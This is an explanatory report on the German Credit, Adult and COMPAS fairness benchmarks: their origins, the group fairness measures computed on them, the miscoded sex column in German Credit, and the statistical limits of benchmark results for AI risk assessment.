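# German Credit, Adult and COMPAS as fairness benchmarks: what they measure, whom they record and which harms they miss

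## What are fairness benchmarks, and how do they enter a risk assessment?

A fairness benchmark is a fixed dataset, with a prediction task and group labels, that researchers use to compare the fairness of different models or methods. A model here is a rule that a computer derives from past records and applies to new cases. For example, it might use an applicant's income and debts to predict whether she will repay a loan. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers act on such predictions. Since about 2008, computer scientists have been asking whether the predictions are wrong more often for one sex or race than for another. To find out, they need records of real people that include both the outcome and the group. The public datasets they have used most often are German Credit, Adult and COMPAS.

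| | German Credit | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Bank customers who had received a loan | Respondents to the Current Population Survey | Defendants whom the COMPAS tool had scored |
| Place | Southern Germany | United States | Broward County, Florida |
| Years | 1973–1975 | 1994 | Scores from 2013–2014, records to 2016 |
| Rows | 1,000 | 48,842 | 7,214 in the usual two-year file |
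| Task: predict whether the person | paid every instalment on time | earns more than $50,000 a year | is arrested again within two years |
| Usual protected attribute | Sex (from a faulty column) or age | Sex or race | Race |

The details of people, places, dates and tasks come from *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), and the row counts come from the commonly used files. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or religion, on which the law forbids discrimination. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial scoring tool that American courts use. The dataset of the same name comes from an outside audit of that tool for racial bias.

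### How a fairness test runs

Each row in these datasets describes one person. Most columns hold facts that a model may use, such as income or prior arrests, and one column holds the target label, the outcome that the model has to predict. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate how a model is trained and tested with a hypothetical loan-approval system and 1,000 people, the same number as in German Credit. The developers use 600 rows to train the model, 100 to choose between versions of it, and 300, left untouched until the end, to test it. During training, they adjust the model until its predictions fit the known outcomes as closely as they can manage. The finished model gives each of the 300 people in the test set a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. The developers then compare these answers with what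 the 300 people actually did.

A fairness test adds one step to this standard test of a predictive model. It sorts the 300 people by group and calculates each group's approval and error rates. In *Fairlearn*, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) describe an open-source software library of that name that takes three columns as input (true outcomes, predictions and group membership) and returns these rates and the differences between them. The calculation uses no other information about the people. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call measures of this kind "oblivious" and prove that they can give exactly the same numbers for two situations with different causes, even though a reasonable person might judge those situations quite differently.

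Researchers who propose a fairness intervention (a change to the data, training or predictions meant to reduce a measured gap) run the test with and without it. They might remove information that correlates with sex from the inputs, constrain the gap during training, or set a separate approval threshold for each group after training. They usually publish a comparison of accuracy and gap for each method on each dataset.

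### The measures

*A* is a person's group, either blue (*b*) or green (*g*). *Y* is the true outcome (1 if the person repays), *Ŷ* is the prediction (1 if the model approves) and *R* is the score behind the prediction.

- Demographic parity holds when the groups receive the favourable prediction at equal rates: Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *g*).
- Equal opportunity holds when the true positive rates are equal, so that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in either group: Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = *b*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = *g*).
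- Equalized odds holds when the true positive rates and the false positive rates are both equal: Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *b*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *g*), for *y* = 1 and for *y* = 0.
- Calibration holds when people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group: Pr(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = *b*) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = *g*), for every score *r*.

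An invented bank shows how far the measures can diverge.

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 32 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, and approved | 16 | 12 |
| All approved | 64 | 44 |

The bank approves 64% of blue applicants and 44% of green ones, so demographic parity fails by 20 percentage points. Equal opportunity holds because the bank approves 80% of the applicants who would repay in each group (48 of 60 blue and 32 of 40 green). Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and it fails because the bank lends to 16 of the 40 blue applicants who would default (40%) and 12 of the 60 green ones (20%).

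Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for two reasons, and this example illustrates both. First, a perfect predictor can fail the test. The groups' base rates (the share of each group that has the outcome in question) differ: 60% of blue applicants would repay and 40% of green ones. A bank that approved exactly those people would make no mistakes but still show a gap of 20 points. Second, a bank can reach parity by choosing at random within one group. If it approved 64 green applicants at random, it would lend to about 26 of the 40 who would repay, down from 32, and to about 38 of the 60 who would not. The approval rates would match, but creditworthy green applicants would be worse off. The first objection is weaker if green applicants default more often because earlier lenders charged them more, since a perfect prediction then carries the old disadvantage forward. Suresh and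 Guttag call this historical bias, and equalizing error rates does not remove it.

The table holds decisions and no scores, so it cannot settle whether the bank's model is calibrated. The nearest check is to compare predictive values, which *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) treats as a weaker version of calibration. Of the approved applicants, 75% of the blue and 73% of the green repay; of the refused, 67% of the blue and 86% of the green would have defaulted. (A score that is calibrated within each group will not in general satisfy equalized odds, a conflict that runs through the whole dispute over COMPAS.)

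No real lender has a table like this one, because lenders don't see whether the people they refused would have repaid. German Credit, for example, contains only people who got their loan.

A further difficulty is that *Y* in practice stands for whatever the label column contains, which is often a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one of interest. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that the COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years. Some arrests are mistaken, and many crimes lead to none. Where police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, the error also differs by group, and an algorithm with equal true positive rates for rearrest may have quite unequal ones for reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach's other example is American hospitals that chose patients for extra care using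 models that predicted the cost of care as a proxy for need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less at the same level of illness, and they made up only 18% of the patients selected by one such model. A comparison of error rates that used recorded costs as *Y* would have the same fault.

### Two meanings of "risk assessment"

The phrase "risk assessment" has two meanings in this literature, and COMPAS appears under both. In criminal justice, it means assessing a person, using an instrument that scores a defendant's chance of rearrest or of missing court. COMPAS draws on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of delinquency, and converts the result to a number from one to ten, which a judge or parole officer may consult.

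An AI risk assessment is a documented judgement of what harm an AI system may do, to whom, how likely it is and how severe. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) describes the two main frameworks. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify, estimate, evaluate and mitigate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. It also has rules about training and test data. The risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute, describes a similar cycle but is voluntary.

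COMPAS is itself a risk assessment instrument, so a court considering buying it could commission an AI risk assessment of it. A model that researchers train on the COMPAS dataset is different from the COMPAS tool because, according to the tool's maker, the dataset lacks several factors that the tool uses.

### From a measured gap to an estimate of harm

Suppose a bank has to assess its lending system before launch, and someone on the team cites a good result on German Credit. The argument from that result to the assessment has four statements.

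1. On German Credit, a certain method cut the equal opportunity gap between younger and older applicants from 10 points to 2.
2. The method reduces such gaps in credit models.
3. The bank's lending system, which uses the method, gives creditworthy people of all ages the same chance of a loan.
4. The risk that the system will harm young applicants unfairly is low.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. Only the 2-point gap is a measurement. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) turns their argument into three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the test cover, and do the two match?

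Even the gap on the dataset rests on the assumptions that the group column is right, that the label means what it appears to mean, and that there are enough people in each group. If the invented bank's 200 applicants were a random sample from a larger population, its equal opportunity gap of zero would have a 95% margin of error of about 16 points in either direction, because it depends on 60 people in one group and 40 in the other. Fan and Wang reviewed 38 fairness audits on benchmark data. Under a rule based only on the size of the gap, the recommendation was corrective action in 32 of them. When they also considered statistical uncertainty and the number of people in the smaller group, 8 remained, and 20 moved to "collect more data". The figure of 8 depends on thresholds they chose, so it does not count real injustices, but the drop from 32 is large enough to make the size of a gap alone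 poor grounds for action.

Applying a result from German Credit to credit models in general assumes external validity, the degree to which a result found on one dataset holds for other people, places, times or systems. No lender today would use a model trained on bank customers from the 1970s, so only the researchers' method could be applied elsewhere. With a language model, by contrast, the model tested may be the one people use. Suresh and Guttag warn that general statements from benchmark comparisons are often statistically invalid, and that developers come to fit their methods to the benchmark. Salaudeen and colleagues note, however, that techniques that raise accuracy on several benchmarks have tended to raise it on new tasks too. This record covers only accuracy, so separate evidence is needed to show whether reductions in a fairness gap also carry over.

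The claim about the bank's own system also depends on the conditions in which the bank uses the model. The applicants may differ from the people in the data, and the bank may choose another threshold. A loan officer may overrule the model, perhaps more readily for some customers than for others. *Reality Check* (2025) states that arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarking is that it cannot account for how people interpret and act on a system's output. Suresh and Guttag report that judges have used risk assessment instruments to help set the length of sentences, although the developers built them to predict reoffending. They also describe a study of Kentucky, which found that testing the instruments in isolation had created unrealistic expectations of their effects. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), anyone assessing a system in use should ask which claim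 a score supports, and under which conditions and assumptions.

An estimate of harm also requires knowing how many people the system will affect, how likely each is to be harmed, and how badly. A gap of 2 points doesn't measure severity, since it might concern a small overdraft or a family's mortgage. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) use a distinction from safety engineering. A measure describes an attribute of a system, such as how it distributes approvals; a hazard exists when that attribute leaves its acceptable range; harm is what people experience as a result. They collected 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 computing articles and found no case where a measurement on a single component, such as a model or a dataset, had been traced to a harm that users experienced. Only about 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting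 them. Their search covered computing venues and ended in early 2024, so it may have missed field studies in other disciplines. Within the literature that produces fairness measures, though, the link from hazard to harm is mostly assumed.

The estimate must also name the harm, and priorities should follow the evidence on likelihood and severity, as *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) recommends. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, defines the three kinds of harm that fairness researchers discuss most. Harms of allocation occur when a system withholds resources or opportunities from a group, such as when it denies them loans, jobs or places in a care programme. Harms of quality of service occur when a system works worse for some people than for others. Speech recognition is the standard example. One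 study found error rates of 0.35 per word for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. People whom the software misheard had to change how they talked. Harms of representation concern how a system portrays a group, as when searches for Black-sounding names brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest".

One cannot tell from the calculation alone which kind of harm is at stake. Rismani and colleagues found similar measures of group disparity under all three kinds, and sorted them by how the original articles had framed them. The natural reading of German Credit and COMPAS is allocation, since a loan or a person's liberty depends on the prediction. Adult fits this reading less easily because nobody allocates anything based on a prediction that someone earns more than $50,000. A gap there becomes a harm of allocation only if one imagines a decision that the data do not contain.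 The measures cannot detect harms of representation in any of the three datasets, because a yes-or-no prediction about repayment, income or rearrest does not portray anyone.

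## How did German Credit, Adult and COMPAS become the standard tests?

German Credit and Adult were already old when researchers first used them to study fairness. Since the mid-1990s, anyone who wanted data for comparing prediction methods had been able to download both for free from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive. COMPAS reached the field in 2016 through a journalistic investigation.

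### The first papers

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, studied rules that a computer extracts from past decisions, such as "applicants who rent and have no savings are bad risks". They showed that such rules can still discriminate after the columns for sex or ethnicity are deleted. Suppose a rule rejects everyone from a district where most people are known to belong to one ethnic group. The rule then works much like one that names the group, a practice Americans call redlining. The paper formally links apparently harmless rules to discriminatory ones and tests the approach on German Credit. The dataset was suitable because it concerned loans and had columns for age, foreign-worker status and what was then believed to be sex.

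The same three researchers used German Credit again in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009), which adds tests of whether a disparity might be due to chance. The dataset became familiar enough that *Lecture 4*, a set of course slides from the German research institute MPI-SWS, compares it with Zachary's karate club, a small social network used as a stock example in network science.

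Adult entered fairness research by a different route. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), Calders and colleagues wanted an accurate model whose predictions do not depend on a given two-valued attribute, which amounts to demographic parity. One of their two solutions, reweighing, can be done by hand. In an invented dataset of 1,000 people, half are women and 300 people earn a high income. If income and sex were unrelated, 150 of the high earners would be women. If only 50 are, each of those 50 rows counts three times in training (150 divided by 50), while each of the 250 high-earning men counts 0.6 times. Once low earners are weighted the same way, income no longer depends on sex in the weighted data, and a model trained on them should depend on it less.

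In 2013, Zemel and colleagues published *Learning Fair Representations*, which introduced a method for re-encoding each person's record to keep what is useful for the prediction and hide which group the person belongs to. They tested it on German Credit, Adult and a set of health records. Anyone who wanted to show an improvement on their method then had a reason to test on German Credit and Adult too.

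In May 2016, the American newsroom ProPublica published "Machine Bias", which reported that the COMPAS tool was biased against Black defendants, and released the data behind the article. According to Bao, Zhou and colleagues in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), the article brought the tool and the dataset to academic and public attention, and computer scientists have relied heavily on the data since. Part of the appeal was that a method that narrowed a gap on COMPAS seemed relevant to a current public controversy about real defendants, unlike one tested on bank customers from the 1970s.

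### Software

Programmers then built the datasets into fairness tools. AI Fairness 360, an open-source library that IBM released in 2018, has loaders for all three, so a researcher can get a prepared dataset with a line or two of code. Fairlearn, the library that Weerts and colleagues describe, has one for Adult. A FAccT tutorial from the same period, *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, introduces another library by working through German Credit.

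A dataset loader saves work, but its developers have already chosen which column is the protected attribute and how to divide people into groups, and most users will keep those choices. The data formats that tools support also influence which datasets researchers use. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) say they restricted their comparison in *Where to Intervene?* to yes-or-no outcomes and two-valued protected attributes partly because AI Fairness 360 supports that format for all its fairness interventions. Adult, COMPAS and German Credit fit the format easily, while data with several outcomes, or with groups that researchers do not want to collapse into two, take more effort.

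### How often researchers used them

The best count of early use comes from Fabris and colleagues. They searched articles from seven large conferences on machine learning, data mining, computer vision and AI ethics, and from a series of workshops, between 2014 and June 2021. They kept those whose titles contained a word such as "fair", "bias", "discrimination" or "parity", and two of them removed by hand the articles that used the word in another sense. In the remaining 558 articles, they found 226 datasets that researchers had audited or used to train or test an algorithm.

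Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35, followed by Communities and Crime (26) and Bank Marketing (19). Only nine datasets were used at least ten times. More than 100 of the 226 datasets appeared once, some because they were not publicly available.

About one article in five used Adult and one in seven used COMPAS. These shares understate how dominant the datasets were in research on tabular data, because the 558 articles also include work on images and text. The sample is also limited to conference and workshop articles with certain words in their titles. German Credit came a distant third, with fewer than half as many uses as COMPAS, although fairness research had begun using it eight years earlier.

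### Why use feeds on itself

Fabris and colleagues think the three datasets probably became standard because of the early papers and ProPublica's article, and that researchers then had clear incentives to keep using them. Bao and colleagues, who include computer scientists and criminal justice specialists, describe those incentives in detail.

A typical machine learning paper proposes a method and has to show that it beats other methods, and the data serve to make that comparison. Once a well-known paper has used a dataset, later authors repeat its experiment so that readers can compare results. Reviewers come to expect this, and they may reject a paper that leaves the dataset out for failing to compare its method with established benchmarks. Each new paper that uses the dataset strengthens the expectation.

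Short deadlines also push researchers toward existing datasets. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where authors may get less than a week to answer reviewers. If a reviewer asks for another experiment, the authors need data they can download the same day, with a row for each person and a column for the group. COMPAS meets those requirements and also counts as "real-world" data. Bao and colleagues note that it can take years to build the relationships that give access to new records from the justice system, and that agencies often restrict sharing. Methods papers may build on one another within a year or two, so a benchmark can look like the settled choice before anyone has had time to collect an alternative.

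This account rests on the experience of people who write and review such papers, not on a count of rejections. But it is plausible, and it explains why mistakes survive, which a simple preference for good data would not. The corrected release of German Credit in 2019 made clear that nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from the data. Researchers who copy an earlier set-up also copy its protected attribute, and papers from 2026 still report results by sex.

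The same habit can lead researchers to misread what a column means. *It's COMPASlicated* reports that one of its co-authors had several times reviewed manuscripts that treated a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would want. Rearrest is the "positive" label in the data, and the usual formula for equal opportunity compares groups on the positive label. A researcher who applies the formula to COMPAS without thought is therefore checking whether people who will be rearrested have the same chance of a high-risk score in each group, and counting that score as an opportunity.

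### The case for a shared test

Still, researchers had a good reason to settle on common data. If two teams test their methods on the same rows, with the same split and the same protected attribute, a difference in the results comes from the methods, whereas if each team uses its own data, the difference could come from either the data or the methods.

Fabris and colleagues criticize all three datasets but acknowledge some merits. The records come from human processes, they include protected attributes, and base rates differ between groups. Differing base rates make the fairness measures conflict, as with the invented bank, so a dataset without them would be a weak test of a fairness intervention.

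Using a known dataset also shows readers that the researchers did not make up data to suit their algorithm. Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations in place of COMPAS for generic comparisons. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true outcome and the exact amount of bias, but readers have reason to worry because someone has to choose the settings. For the simulated data in their comparison, Angelozzi and Arcolezi tried different values until the fairness measures showed strong bias. That is reasonable for a stress test, but the resulting data may not resemble any real population.

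These merits justify a limited use. Researchers can use a shared dataset to show that a new method runs, and that it narrows a gap by more than an older method does on the same records. Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism towards any larger claim about the world that rests on experiments with these three datasets. An AI risk assessment should therefore not trust a result more because the benchmark is called "standard", since the word describes what other researchers have used.

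### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept using these datasets despite criticism. In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for computer science articles that mention both software and fairness. They updated the search in September 2025 and narrowed 1,722 results to 95 studies, about half of which used Adult.

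| Dataset | Fabris and colleagues: 558 articles, 2014 to June 2021 | Nepomuceno and Petrillo: 95 studies, search updated September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 (21%) | 48 (51%) |
| COMPAS | 81 (15%) | 30 (32%) |
| German Credit | 35 (6%) | 37 (39%) |
| Bank Marketing | 19 (3%) | 27 (28%) |
| Credit Card Default | 11 (2%) | 18 (19%) |

The three datasets lead in both fields covered by the table. German Credit is a distant third at the big conferences but second in software engineering. The table doesn't show growth over time, because the second column of figures covers software engineering, a narrower field with its own customs, and some of its studies date from the same years as those in the first. Reweighing, an older method, was still the fairness intervention that the 95 studies mentioned most often.

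Four papers from 2026 show the range of current practice. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) uses all three datasets and no others. It studies boosting, which combines many very simple prediction rules and trains each new one by giving more weight to the people the earlier ones got wrong. Asiaee and Aryan adjust these weights to balance the groups, and prove a bound on how much the adjustment can slow learning. They use the datasets to check the theory and compare their method with other methods, much as Bao and colleagues describe.

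Angelozzi and Arcolezi ask whether fairness interventions still work when a model learns from artificial records, which a program generates with added noise to protect the privacy of the real people. The other two papers concern tabular foundation models, whose initial training uses a great many tables, often artificial ones. A user then gives the model some labelled rows from a new table, and it predicts the missing labels in the rest without further training. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) examines one of these models, TabPFN. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues build fairness into the initial training.

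| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asiaee and Aryan | 48,842 rows; sex | 5,278 rows; race | 1,000 rows; sex | None |
| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | 47,621 rows; sex | 5,050 rows; race | Not used | Newer census data from Utah; simulated data |
| *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* | About 48,000 rows; race and sex | Not used | Not used | Heart, Bank and Law |
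| Kenfack and colleagues | Sex, race and age | Race | Sex and age | 120 tasks from newer census data; Diabetes, Law School and CelebA |

Differences in row counts weaken the argument that shared datasets make results comparable. Two papers from the same year report results on COMPAS, but one uses 5,278 of the 7,214 defendants in the usual file and the other uses 5,050. Fabris and colleagues had warned that COMPAS lacks an adequate standard procedure for cleaning the data, which makes methods hard to compare. A reader who compares figures from two papers may be comparing different selections of people as well as different methods.

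Kenfack and colleagues have moved furthest toward newer data. Their main test uses 120 tasks from Folktables, a collection drawn from a large American census survey of 2018. Adult, COMPAS and German Credit appear only in a second test, on 12 tasks from six older datasets, which is meant to show that the result does not depend on a single source. On those 12 tasks, the average demographic parity gap fell from 9.7 points with a leading ordinary model to 4.9 with one version of their model, while accuracy fell from 79% to 75%. Half of the 12 tasks come from Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, but the average cannot show whether the method helped on any one of these datasets.

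Four papers are too few to represent the field, but they agree with the mapping study that newer collections have mostly been added to the old datasets rather than replacing them. Nepomuceno and Petrillo do not include Folktables among the nine datasets they list. All four papers use Adult, while German Credit and COMPAS seem easier to leave out. Adult also influences tests that use other data, since one of the five Folktables problems in the main test is again to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Kenfack and colleagues explain why their method matters with the example of a hypothetical bank that wants to make this prediction about its clients.

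## What does German Credit record, and can it reveal sex discrimination?

German Credit holds the repayment records of 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. It cannot reveal sex discrimination because the column that researchers read as sex mixes women with men, and because the data leave out the people the bank refused.

### From a bank to a public archive

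Fabris and colleagues trace the data to Walter Häußler, who used them in the late 1970s for a doctoral thesis on automated credit decisions. He worked at Hypo Bank, so they think the records probably came from there. Hans Hofmann of the University of Hamburg presumably gave the file to Statlog, a European project that compared prediction methods, and someone at Strathclyde University passed it to the UCI repository, which published it in November 1994. Some researchers mistake the year of publication for the year of the loans. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025), for example, dates the bank's data to 1994, about twenty years too late.

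*Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the UCI Machine Learning Repository listing that most researchers have relied on, gives 20 attributes for each borrower. They include the state of the checking and savings accounts, the length, purpose and amount of the loan, past credit, job, housing, age, dependants and whether the borrower was a foreign worker. One attribute combines sex with marital status. The target label marks 700 credits as "good", meaning the borrower paid every instalment on time, and 300 as "bad", meaning anything from a late payment to default.

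The listing also has a cost matrix, in which accepting a bad credit costs 5 and refusing a good one costs 1. If *p* is the chance that a borrower turns out bad, lending costs 5*p* on average and refusing costs 1 − *p*, so a model should approve only people for whom *p* is below one in six. On the full dataset, approving everyone would cost 1,500 and refusing everyone only 700, even though approving everyone is right 70% of the time. A researcher who ignores the matrix and maximizes accuracy will approve anyone for whom *p* is below one half. The gap between groups can change with the threshold, so two papers may report different gaps for the same model on the same rows.

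### Whom the sample leaves out

The data includes only people whom a bank clerk had judged creditworthy. According to Fabris and colleagues, Häußler thought a representative sample of applicants was unworkable because the bank would have had to lend to everyone who asked. Many papers nonetheless describe the rows as applicants. For example, *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) calls them 1,000 credit applications.

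The difference is crucial for a study of discrimination. Suppose that 100 men and 100 equally creditworthy women apply to an invented bank, which accepts 80 of the men and 50 of the women, and that nine in ten borrowers of each sex repay. A dataset of the bank's loans would show 80 men and 50 women with equal repayment rates. Nobody could tell from it whether the bank had unfairly refused women or fewer women had applied. Fabris and colleagues point out that leaving out refused applicants matters less if a model will only re-check people a clerk has already approved, but that is rarely the intended use in fairness papers.

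The second distortion was deliberate. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the data, describes the bad credits as "heavily oversampled". The compilers included far more of them than the bank's normal business would have produced, to give prediction methods enough failures to learn from. If the true rate of bad credits had been 5% (an invented figure), oversampling to 30% would have multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by about eight, and a model trained on the data would estimate a typical borrower's risk at 30% instead of 5%.

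Oversampling bad borrowers affects some fairness measures more than others. A group's approval rate depends on its mix of good and bad borrowers, so the demographic parity gap in the data may differ from the gap among the bank's actual customers. If the compilers drew at random within each class, equal opportunity and equalized odds are unaffected, because they are calculated separately for good and bad borrowers. Calibration can also still be compared across groups, since oversampling multiplies the odds by the same factor in each group, although the risk scores are too high.

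### The correction of 2019

Ulrike Grömping, a statistician in Berlin, produced the corrected release after comparing the UCI file with a copy at the University of Munich and with older German publications. She found that the 1994 listing gave the wrong meanings for many codes.

The University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, a supplement to a statistics textbook, reproduces the Munich description of the data. It explains that the codes are points based on the judgement of experienced loan officers. A customer without a checking account gets 1 point, and a customer whose account holds at least 200 marks or receives a regular salary payment gets 4. The 1994 listing names the categories in the same order as the German table but numbers them consecutively, which suggests that somebody overlooked the column of points.

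As a result, the 394 customers with the healthiest accounts appear in the 1994 listing as people with no checking account. About half of the people who actually had no account were bad credits, but only 12% of these 394 were, so anyone who trusts the listing will conclude that having no account is a sign of reliability.

The column for sex and marital status was renumbered in the same way. The loan officers gave 2 points both to women who were married, separated or divorced and to single men. The file stores only the points, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The German table gives separate percentages for the two groups, and the numbers of people below are calculated from those percentages.

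| Code in the file | Meaning in the 1994 listing | Correct meaning | People | Sex that researchers assign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A91 | Man, divorced or separated | Man, divorced or separated | 50 | Male |
| A92 | Woman, divorced, separated or married | Woman, divorced, separated or married (106), or single man (204) | 310 | Female |
| A93 | Single man | Man, married or widowed | 548 | Male |
| A94 | Man, married or widowed | Single woman | 92 | Male |
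| A95 | Single woman | Not in use | 0 | Female |

Two-thirds of the people researchers have counted as women were therefore men, and nearly half of the actual women were counted as men. The usual procedure gives the wrong sex for 296 of the 1,000 borrowers. Relabelling A94 as female would correct 92 of these errors, but nobody can tell which of the 310 people with code A92 are women. A smaller problem is that the German table has no category for widows.

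The error creates a disparity that the real groups do not show.

| | Borrowers | Bad credits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Women" in the usual coding | 310 | 109 | 35.2% |
| "Men" in the usual coding | 690 | 191 | 27.7% |
| Women, from the German table | 198 | 59 | 29.8% |
| Men, from the German table | 802 | 241 | 30.0% |

*Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019), published a few months before the correction, reports that women were 27% more likely than men to receive a "bad" credit score. This figure is the ratio of the first two rows. The paper also describes the label as a score awarded to the borrower, but the label records whether the borrower paid. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) uses the same 310 "women" and 690 "men" to demonstrate a test for gender discrimination.

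The near-equal rates in the last two rows don't rule out discrimination by the bank, because they cover only the borrowers it accepted. Women make up a fifth of these borrowers. Few women may have applied, or the clerks may have turned many away, and we can't tell which from the data. The points are the closest thing to evidence of how the bank weighed a customer's sex. If the note about loan officers applies to this column, the officers openly scored customers on sex and marital status, rating single women highest and divorced men lowest.

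The two codes in the foreign-worker column are reversed. According to the 1994 listing, more than 95% of the borrowers were foreign workers, while the German table implies that there were 37. *Mitigating Credit Risk in Banking*, a set of workshop slides by Raco, reproduces a script attributed to Grömping that corrects the column by subtracting each code from 3, which swaps 1 and 2. The script does the same for the number of dependants.

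### Which results survive

A model receives the codes, not their descriptions, so the errors do not change its predictions. Comparisons of methods' accuracy on these 1,000 rows still hold, as do results by age, which the file records correctly in years. Fabris and colleagues say the reversed foreign-worker code has no effect on numerical results for the same reason. The reversal leaves the size of a gap unchanged but switches which group appears riskier. Of the 37 foreign workers, 4 were bad credits (11%), compared with 31% of everyone else, but a reader of the 1994 listing would think the foreign workers were the riskier group. Four people are too few to support a conclusion either way.

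Explanations of a model's decisions are worse affected, because they depend on what the inputs mean. The checking account is one example. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) provides another. It splits the combined column into "sex" and "marital status", finds a direct statistical link between sex and age, and asks whether a model made fair for one would be fair for the other. The link may simply reflect the single men in the "female" group, who are likely to be young.

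Results by sex are the hardest to defend. An experiment in which a fairness intervention narrows the "sex" gap shows that the method can narrow a gap between two sets of rows, but it shows nothing about women and men, because one set is mostly single men and the other includes all the single women. Fabris and colleagues call such experiments noisy at best and advise fairness researchers not to use the column.

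### Sex after the correction

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 22 publications on German Credit, ten of which reported extracting sex or gender. Its collection ends in 2021, so some of the ten may predate the correction, but the practice has continued. *First-See-Then-Design* (April 2026) derives a two-valued gender from the combined column and says it is following earlier work. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) also uses gender. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) justifies the choice of sex by citing the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union and Germany's equal treatment law. These laws are good reasons to study sex discrimination in lending, but the column is still unreliable. That paper's version of the data has only nine attributes, one of which is sex, so a user would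 never see the combined code that might have raised a doubt.

Software also spreads the error. The current documentation of AI Fairness 360 still lists sex and age as the default protected attributes for German Credit, with men as the privileged group. The source code of an older version converts A92 and A95 to "female" and the other three codes to "male", then drops the original column by default. A researcher who loads the data this way gets a column called "sex" without any warning about the error.

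### Age as the alternative

Researchers who want a protected attribute that the file does contain can use age. In the German table, 80 of the 190 borrowers aged 25 or under were bad credits (42%), against 27% of older borrowers. This substantial difference in base rates makes age a demanding test for a fairness intervention.

Researchers agree less on who counts as young. The main AIF360 loader follows a 2009 paper by Kamiran and Calders and puts people aged 25 or under in the disadvantaged group. A second AIF360 loader sets the cutoff just below 25, so it excludes 25-year-olds from that group. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* defines youth as 0 to 26, and *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse* divides people at 30, which more than doubles the younger group. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* treats age as a financial feature, like the amount and length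 of the loan, rather than as a protected attribute.

*FairContrast* (2025) uses 25 on the grounds that earlier research had identified it as the split with the greatest potential for discriminatory impact. If that research used German Credit, the choice inflates the measured gap, because the cut-off with the largest gap in one sample will usually show a smaller gap in the next. Any single cut-off near 25 also puts a borrower of 26 in the same group as one of 75, which would make discrimination against old people very hard to find, especially as only 23 borrowers were 65 or over.

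### What 300 test rows can detect

Even with a sound protected attribute, 1,000 rows limit what a test can show. *Comparing Credit Risk Estimates in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) uses a common arrangement, with 700 rows for training and 300 for testing. About 57 of those 300 people will be 25 or under. Suppose a model approves 34 of them, or 60%. The standard error of a proportion is the square root of *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*, where *q* is the proportion and *n* the number of people:

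√(0.6 × 0.4 / 57) ≈ 0.065

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the approval rate for young customers in general could plausibly be between 47% and 72%.

If the model approves 75% of the 243 older people, the demographic parity gap is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 29. Equal opportunity is harder to measure because it compares only people with good credit, and only about 33 of them are young. If the model approves 23 of those 33 and 142 of the 177 older people with good credit, the gap is 10 points, but the interval runs from 27 points against the young to 6 points in their favour.

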